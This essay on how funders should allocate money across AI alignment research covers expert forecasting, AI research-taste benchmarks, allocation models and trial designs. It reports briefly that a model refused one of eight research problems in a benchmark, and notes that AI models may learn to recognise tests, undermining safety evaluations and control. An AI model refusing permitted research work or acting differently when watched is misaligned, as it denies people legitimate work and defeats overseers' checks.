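People remember the research results that surprised experts, and these are a poor sample for judging how well experts predict. Suppose experts favour ten of 50 research directions, and four of those ten succeed, as do six of the other 40. The experts have skill, since their favourites succeed 40% of the time and the others 15%. But a history of the field's surprises would include the six favourites that failed and the six unexpected successes, and leave out the four favourites that succeeded and the 34 other directions that failed, so readers would wrongly conclude that the experts had no skill.

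A fair test would list every research direction from a particular year and follow all of them. Arb Research's annual reviews are a good starting point because they cover the whole field and also track work that didn't succeed. But the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry in 2025, and they admit that the reviews mostly capture work that is already easy to describe. A list based on them would miss some early ideas, as Japan's surveys did.

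### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress affect which safety problems seem urgent. Suppose a theory of safe AI would take eight years to develop and would have a value of 10 if it were ready before the systems it is meant for. If it has a 70% chance of being ready in time, its expected value is 7. If faster AI progress reduces that chance to 30%, its expected value falls to 3, even though the theory is no less likely to be right.

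Experts have often expected AI progress to be slower than it was. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

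The four questions are almost a single test because they all concern one technology, and an unexpected jump in its abilities would make the forecasts wrong on all of them. Still, the errors were in the same direction as Dalrymple's at ARIA, and a funder that believed these forecasts would have underestimated how soon it would need methods for supervising very capable systems. More accurate forecasts would have helped the funder see which problems were urgent, but would not have shown which methods would solve them.

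### Guessing which idea will work

Some studies test prediction more directly, by asking people or models to guess a result that researchers can check. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways to get past a model's safeguards, and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas in language processing, human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A language model trained on thousands of earlier pairs and able to search the literature was right 64.4% of the time, which corresponds to an r of about 0.44 by the formula above. Leading models without that training did no better than chance.

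These pairs were hard to judge because both ideas had been good enough to publish. The experts might have done much better at telling a plausible idea from a hopeless one. A benchmark score is also a narrow measure of value, as sparse autoencoders showed. But funders often have to choose between proposals that all look respectable, and these experts had no measurable skill at that kind of choice.

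For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either an expert or an AI model, and each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying it out. Reviewers had first rated the AI's ideas higher than the experts', but the AI's scores fell further once the work was done, which erased its lead. Alignment funders should expect the same problem with applications written by AI, which may sound more promising than the research turns out to be.

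AI models aren't yet a good replacement for reviewers of safety proposals either. On the pairs that the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed about most, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' preference 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. The test was somewhat unfair to the models because, as a commenter on *TASTE* pointed out, only the people had discussed their judgements with each other. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for.

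### Choosing the next experiment

AI models do much better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested people and models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Participants designed each experiment and interpreted the result. The same separate AI agent wrote and ran everyone's code, so that programming skill would not decide the outcome. Each attempt had 40 hours on one powerful AI chip.

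Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for that problem. They measured

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed

with both times taken at a score that both had reached. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

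The average covers only seven of the eight problems because Opus 5.5 refused to work on the other one. The multipliers also varied enormously between problems, so the exact figure is less certain than the conclusion that the model had caught up with good researchers at this kind of work. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and about every three months after that. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend for nine months would have expected an increase of about 56%, but the later trend gives an eightfold increase.

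Jaffe and Sherburn also put the faster trend into a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the trend in small experiments also holds at the largest AI companies. Still, one new benchmark could move the date by more than a year and a half, which matters to a funder planning an eight-year programme.

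Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Using the previous experiment's score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.61, on a scale adjusted for how much scores usually changed. Because scores varied randomly between repeated runs, the average error could not fall below about 0.21. The best models' error was about halfway between these two figures. So they could predict a good deal about the next experiment, but they had seen the results of earlier experiments in the same series, which reviewers of a new proposal usually don't have.

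### Choosing a direction for years

*TastyBench*, a post on measuring research judgement, distinguishes "strategic taste", or choosing which problem to work on, from "tactical taste", or choosing how to approach it. TasteVal tests tactical taste. It gives everyone the problem and a reliable score, while an alignment funder has to decide which problem is worth years of work, often without a reliable score.

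When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried this harder version. But we would expect a drop, and most alignment problems are closer to the version without a score.

The models also rarely proposed new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model check 540 of the models' submissions for components not already in the literature, and it found none. It found none in the human submissions either, so the problems and the short time allowed may partly explain the result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had not seen. At best, the models achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. This comparison puts the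 models at a disadvantage, because Owen and Bye chose a human technique that had already succeeded, and many human ideas would also have fallen short.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, including planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings. A model with these weaknesses could run experiments efficiently but on a bad question.

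Tests of strategic judgement mostly measure whether a model can predict what other researchers will do. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* ranks 200 papers from early 2024 by how quickly they gathered citations, then tests whether models can identify the successful ones from the approach alone. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature up to 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were much worse at predicting specific approaches and judging which work was likely to succeed.

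Predicting the field's broad direction is of limited use to a funder that wants to support neglected work. In 2024, a model that predicted this well would have recommended sparse autoencoders because interpretability researchers were moving toward them. It would have correctly predicted what researchers would publish but been wrong about how useful the method would be.

People have trouble improving their strategic judgement because feedback is slow and scarce. A researcher in TasteVal finds out within hours whether an experiment worked and can adjust the next one. Funding staff who choose a direction for five years may see only a handful of results in their whole careers, and they have often left by the time the results arrive.

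AI could help by making it cheaper to test ideas before choosing which to fund. At $282 per proposal, a first set of experiments on 100 proposals would cost about $28,000, roughly the size of an average Manifund grant. This would work only for proposals that can start with a small experiment and a clear measure of success. The experiment should also compare the proposed method with a simple alternative. Sparse autoencoders, for example, looked promising until researchers compared them with linear probes.

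## How to divide a budget across alignment directions

A cheap first experiment can improve a funder's estimate of how promising a direction is, but the funder still has to decide how much money to give each direction. A simple model helps show which considerations matter most. Its numbers are invented because nobody has measured how promising any alignment direction is.

### Spending where the next pound adds most

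Let the expected value of spending x on a direction be

value = p × (1 − e^(−x/k))

Here p is the direction's promise, the value we would expect from unlimited spending if a full solution counts as 1. The constant k sets how fast returns diminish: spending k achieves 63% of p, and spending twice as much achieves 86%. The next pound adds

(p ÷ k) × e^(−x/k)

and should go to whichever direction makes this highest.

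If direction A has a p of 0.3 and direction B has a p of 0.1, both with a k of £10m, A's first pound adds three times as much as B's. Once A has received about £11m (10 × ln 3), its next pound adds only as much as B's first, and the two should share any further money equally. A £10m budget therefore goes entirely to A, while a £30m budget gives about £20.5m to A and £9.5m to B.

| Budget | Best split (A / B) | Value of best split | Value of equal shares | Value of everything in A |
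|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10m | £10m / £0 | 0.190 | 0.157 | 0.190 |
| £30m | £20.5m / £9.5m | 0.323 | 0.311 | 0.285 |
| £100m | £55.5m / £44.5m | 0.398 | 0.397 | 0.300 |

Small funders should concentrate their budgets on fewer directions than large funders, even if they agree on each direction's odds of success. Large funders also lose less if they misjudge those odds. Splitting the budget equally loses 17% of the achievable value at £10m, 4% at £30m and almost nothing at £100m.

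A small funder also has to account for what others spend. If others have already put £15m into A, a new funder with £10m should give about £7m to B and £3m to A. Once others have put £21m into A, the new funder should give all £10m to B.

How widely a funder should spread its money depends largely on whether returns diminish. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, looked for the best way to divide money among about 4,400 researchers, using their past records to predict later performance. The best lottery they found funded only five people, and they conclude that funders who want variety have to adopt it as a separate goal. But their measure of success multiplies each researcher's share of the money by a performance score, so a researcher's hundredth million counts for as much as the first. That assumption always favors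 concentrating the money. If returns diminish, a large funder has reason to spread its money even if variety isn't one of its goals.

### Errors in the odds

Uncertainty about p doesn't change the split if the estimates are right on average. However, the direction with the highest estimate is the one a funder has most likely overrated, so the funder should move its estimates towards their average. If its judgement of directions had a predictive validity of 0.2, about what NIH reviewers seem to achieve for projects, and its estimates varied as much as the true values, it should keep only a fifth of the gap between A and B. A's estimate would fall from 0.3 to 0.22, and B's would rise from 0.1 to 0.18. The funder with £30m should then give £16m to A and £14m to B, and even the funder with £10m should give B £4m.

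Giving the larger share to the wrong direction also loses more than giving it to the right one gains. With £30m, giving £20.5m to A and £9.5m to B beats equal shares by 0.012 if A is the better direction, but loses by 0.040 if B is. The uneven split is therefore worth making only if the funder is at least about 77% sure that A is better.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that such confidence is hard to gain. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reports that the US authorities began with five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. The ranking of these methods by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but the authorities cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later.

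People in alignment disagree about a research direction's odds of success even in hindsight. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complained that jobs and funding are biased against ambitious safety research and wanted to celebrate people who had taken risks that didn't pay off. One commenter replied that interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall because of what its researchers could have done instead, but was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its theoretical work.

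Early results can correct some of these errors. Suppose a funder with £30m knows that one direction has a p of 0.3 and the other 0.1, but not which is which. It could spend £5m on each, learn the answer and then divide the remaining £20m, which would raise the expected value from 0.311 to 0.323, a 4% gain. If the true figures were 0.39 and 0.01, the gain would be 16%. Learning is therefore most valuable when the directions differ widely, provided the early results can distinguish them.

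### Directions that fail together

The model adds the values of A and B as if they were independent. But often either of two methods would solve the problem alone, and both may depend on the same assumption. For example, safety tests, AI control and experiments on model organisms could all mislead researchers if AI models learn to recognise when they are being tested.

Suppose two directions each have a 30% chance of solving a problem. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. Suppose instead that both depend on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and that if it is true, each independently has a 60% chance of success. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 42%. Adding the second direction therefore raises the chance of success by 21 percentage points if the directions are independent, but by only 12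 if they share the assumption. An independent direction with a 17% chance of success would add about as much as the one that shares the assumption.

Funders have good reason to support an approach that most of their advisers think is unlikely to work, if it depends on different assumptions from the rest of the portfolio. But Franzoni and Veugelers warn that it can be hard to tell whether research paths are correlated, especially across fields with different goals. This is easier for alignment funders because their directions share a goal. They could ask each applicant what would have to be true for the project to matter, then compare the answers across the portfolio.

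### Side by side or one at a time

In the 1950s, the economist Richard Nelson worked at RAND on how many competing designs the US Air Force should develop at once. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended parallel projects when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

Nelson's 1961 example is a fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design. A good design takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and any other takes another $100 million and 50 months. Nelson compared building one prototype with building several at once. Scherer added the option of building them one at a time and stopping at the first good design. The figures for three prototypes at once follow from the same assumptions.

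| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4m | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one. Building them one after another is cheapest but takes 15 months longer than building two at once, so it is the better choice only if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million. At Nelson's figure of $1 million a month, building three at once is best.

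Scherer also considered attempts that each have only a 1% chance of success. In one case, the most profitable one-year plan was 108 attempts, with a 66% chance of at least one success. The most profitable two-year plan allowed up to 174 attempts and raised that chance to 83%, because the funder could skip the second year if the first produced a success. A third or fourth year added little to profits. For an alignment funder, this favours two rounds of grants over one large commitment.

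If a funder does take directions one at a time, it also has to decide where to start. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) compares two technologies, of which a company would use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and has an equal chance of being worth 100 or 55. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of being worth 240 and an 80% chance of being worth nothing. After discounting at 10% per period, starting with omega is worth 56.3 on average and starting with alpha 55.9. Omega comes out ahead, even though alpha looks better in almost every way, because the company never has to pay for alpha if omega succeeds.

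Weitzman's rule gives every option a "reservation price", the size of a sure reward that would make it just worth testing the option. The searcher tests the option with the highest price first, and stops on finding something worth more than the price of every remaining option. For a project that costs c and produces R with probability P and nothing otherwise, the reservation price without discounting is

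reservation price = R − c ÷ P

Only the chance of a very good result affects this price, so bad outcomes don't count against a long shot beyond what it costs to try. If all successes are worth the same, the rule is to start with the direction with the highest chance of success per pound.

*Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) proves that the rule holds for many kinds of learning during the search. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) finds that the order of testing can change if the searcher may adopt an option without testing it. That exception could matter here because AI companies sometimes have to release a model with whatever safeguard is ready.

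A deadline matters even more, and Weitzman's rule doesn't account for one. If the company needs an answer within two periods, starting with omega is worth only 19.7, because there is no time to try alpha if omega fails. Developing both at once is worth 55.9. Choosing the right order added less than 1%, so alignment funders who expect very capable systems within a few years should worry more about starting promising directions in time than about their order.

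Deadlines also change the shares. A funder can multiply each p by the chance that the research will be ready before the systems it is meant for. If A (p = 0.3) is a theory with a 30% chance of being ready in time, and B (p = 0.1) is a practical method with a 90% chance, both end up at 0.09 and should get equal shares.

### What governments and foundations should leave to each other

The two kinds of funder differ in more than their budgets.

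| | Governments | Foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Size | £27m for Britain's Alignment Project, £59m for Safeguarded AI | More than $1bn expected from Coefficient Giving in 2026 |
| Speed | Up to eight months from deadline to contract in the EU's 2026 call | Days to a few months |
| Accountability | To ministers, legislatures and auditors | To donors and a board |
| Visible failure | Opponents can use it against the programme | Few outsiders can punish it |
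| Independence from AI companies | Mostly tax money, but some programmes accept company contributions | Often depends on wealth from AI |

Franzoni and Veugelers argue that demands for accountability push public funders towards safe projects with quick results. Their example is the NIH, whose special programmes for high-risk research receive about 0.15% of its outside research budget and fund only around 5% of applicants. Foundations are freer to fund projects that may fail, and they can decide quickly. Astralis Foundation, for example, promised a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight for *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, its $10 million call for policy research.

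Foundations are less independent. Coefficient Giving has investments in AI, and has promised a malaria charity future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments (Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026)). Stan reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add as much money to American philanthropy as four or five Gates Foundations spend in a year, but much of it would disappear if AI shares fell. Governments could keep paying, though perhaps not easily. One person who answered Chen said that Anthropic employees expect an AI slowdown to bring down the whole economy.

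Governments are therefore better placed to pay for things that need to last or require legal authority, such as shared computing for universities, secret test sets that need renewing every year, and secure access to companies' models. They should also pay for independent checks of company safeguards, because a foundation whose money came from those companies will find it harder to convince people that it is neutral. Foundations can make the first small grants to unproven directions, fill urgent gaps while a government drafts its call for proposals, and support research that might embarrass a government.

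Governments and foundations should both leave companies to pay for alignment work that makes their products better. Companies can also supply things that outsiders can't buy, above all access to unreleased models. Smaller contributions help too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models with downloadable weights, and its list of topics is deliberately open. But researchers can only use the credits on the company's own service, and a government or foundation would still have to pay their salaries.

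The boundaries between what different funders support shouldn't be too strict. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplicated research is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, though competing firms may do too much of it. If only governments paid for theory, one mistaken official could leave a good theory without support.

### How to avoid one list

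Funders can choose the same alignment directions without copying each other. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that many scientific problems, and many possible strategies for solving them, are public knowledge. Funders who read the same papers and consult the same experts will tend to favour the same directions.

In the allocation model, funders can achieve less when they ignore one another. Ten such funders with £10m each would all put everything into A and together achieve 0.300, while a single funder with £100m, or ten that coordinated, would achieve 0.398.

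Funders could coordinate by checking what others already support in Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources. The database would be more useful if funders also published their plans, since grants may become public only after others have made their decisions.

Lightcone Commons goes further by letting funders split the cost of a project and rely on evaluators with strong track records, while each keeps control of its own giving. This could save a small foundation a lot of work. It could also recreate the problem if most funders rely on the same few evaluators, because one evaluator's errors would then affect many funders' grants. Funders could share their spending plans but keep their judgements separate, for example by writing down their own estimates of p before looking at anyone else's.

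### When research gets cheaper

If AI halves the cost of every kind of research, k falls by half, which has the same effect as doubling everyone's budget. The £10m funder, who should previously have given everything to A, should now give B about £2.2m. Scherer found a similar effect in simulations where a few projects were worth far more than the rest. The best number of attempts was about 20 when each cost $8,000, 50 at $6,000, and at least 100 at $4,000 or less. These figures depend partly on lucky draws, but funders should clearly make more attempts when each one is cheaper.

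Costs won't fall equally, however. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a tilt towards safer questions. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

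The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, and most of the study's researchers work for Google or Google DeepMind. Alignment researchers also rarely need a wet laboratory, but they face their own version of the bottleneck because a method that does well on a benchmark may fail on a real system. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

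Suppose a research result costs £100,000 to produce and £50,000 to check. A funder with £3m gets 20 checked results and spends a third of the money on checking. If AI cuts the cost of production to £10,000 and checking still costs £50,000, the same £3m pays for 50 checked results, but checking takes 83% of the money. Output is only 2.5 times as large, although production is ten times cheaper. If the funder kept spending £2m on production and £1m on checking, it would get 200 results, but 180 of them would be unchecked.

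Directions with cheap, reliable checks gain the most. If B were research on machine-checked proofs, its k might fall from £10m to £2m while A's stayed the same. B should then get the first £1m of any budget and about £2.5m of £10m, even though it is still a third as promising as A. A funder that followed only these numbers could neglect problems whose solutions are hard to check, so funders should also pay people to make checking cheaper in the more promising directions.

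AI could also make researchers' ideas more alike. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT and found that, when exploring research directions, they often asked it to propose what to investigate. This doesn't show that they all got the same suggestions. But if applicants, reviewers and funders all consult a few similar models, an open call may bring in less variety than the number of applications suggests.

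### Three ways to spend £30 million

A funder could leave most of the choice to researchers by putting £24m into an open call and £6m into named gaps. The best argument for this is that researchers know about methods the funder has never heard of, which seems to have been the case in the US Air Force's open competitions. A mistake in the funder's list of gaps would also affect only a fifth of the budget. The main danger is that the open grants cluster in a few popular directions, since a panel that scores proposals one by one can't notice this. Franzoni and Veugelers also report that unconventional proposals do particularly badly when they compete directly with conventional ones.

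If the proportions were reversed, the funder would spend £24m on three or four problems it chose itself. This is the best way to get work that nobody would propose alone, such as a set of secretly planted flaws, several competing methods for finding them, and a separate team to check the winners. The funder can also pay for every step of a safety argument that is useless if one step is missing. But most of the budget then depends on the funder's estimates of p, and the errors that matter most are the ones its advisers share. A list of chosen problems can also go out of date before the research starts, as nearly happened with ARIA's £18m award.

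The third design would start by spending £10m on 40 grants of £250,000, spread over about ten directions, with applicants free to propose their own methods. After a year, the funder would put £15m into the work that had gone best. It would reserve the other £5m from the start for theory that can't show results within a year. This design makes the most use of early results, and Scherer's calculations suggest that two rounds capture most of the benefit.

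The weakness of funding in stages is the decision after the first year about whether to continue. An inaccurate test can be worse than none, as the stop-or-continue example for managed portfolios showed, and researchers who expect a test will choose projects that can pass it. Franzoni and Veugelers think funding in stages suits projects that can start small and be tested quickly, which they say are rare in the natural sciences. Many alignment experiments fit because researchers can run them on small models. But good researchers may not leave secure jobs for a one-year grant, so the funder might have to guarantee salaries for longer than it guarantees the project.

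The third design looks best for a funder that has a reliable early test and little idea which direction will succeed. Without such a test, the funder would be allocating the £15m based on noise, and the open call would be safer.

### A trial of selection methods

Franzoni and Veugelers call for controlled experiments on new ways of selecting research. An alignment funder could run one within an ordinary funding round by comparing a review panel with a programme manager.

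Suppose the funder receives 800 eligible proposals. The panel and the manager each choose 160 without seeing the other's choices. If they agree on half, 80 proposals are on both lists, and each list has 80 that the other doesn't. The funder pays for the 80 they agree on, then draws lots to fund 50 of the remaining 80 on each list. At £150,000 each, the 180 grants would cost £27m, which is the budget of the Alignment Project.

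The comparison uses only the disputed proposals, because proposals on both lists don't help determine which method is better. With 50 funded projects in each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations. That corresponds to a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between the complete lists, which is about what the funder would gain if one method had a predictive validity of 0.4 and the other 0.2. A trial that gave each method a separate pool of proposals would need about 400 grants to detect the same 0.28 difference.

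Tracking the 60 disputed proposals that lose the draw would also help the funder estimate how much its grants added, though with so few proposals it could detect only a large effect. The funder should give all the funded projects the same support, so that a manager's help after the award isn't mistaken for good selection. This design wouldn't show whether managers are better at choosing projects that work well as a set. To test that, several funders would have to randomly assign whole budgets to panels or managers and pool the results.

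Comparing a call that lists priority areas with an open one requires a different design, because the wording of a call affects what people propose. The funder could randomly divide universities and research organisations into two groups and send each group one version of the call. Each group would compete for the same amount of money, and the same reviewers would score both without knowing which version applicants had received. Some applicants would hear about the other version from colleagues. The funder should still compare the groups as originally assigned, though this would probably make any real difference look smaller.

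Before either trial starts, the funder has to decide how to measure success. After one year, assessors who don't know how a project was selected could check whether another team can reproduce its main result. After three years, they could check whether an AI developer uses the project's method. For theoretical work, they could judge whether other researchers have built on the result or found a fatal flaw. The funder should also count the running costs of each selection method.

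Some of the methods may be obsolete by the time the three-year results arrive, but the one-year results will favour quick projects. The funder should therefore publish both and decide in advance how large a difference would make it change its selection method.
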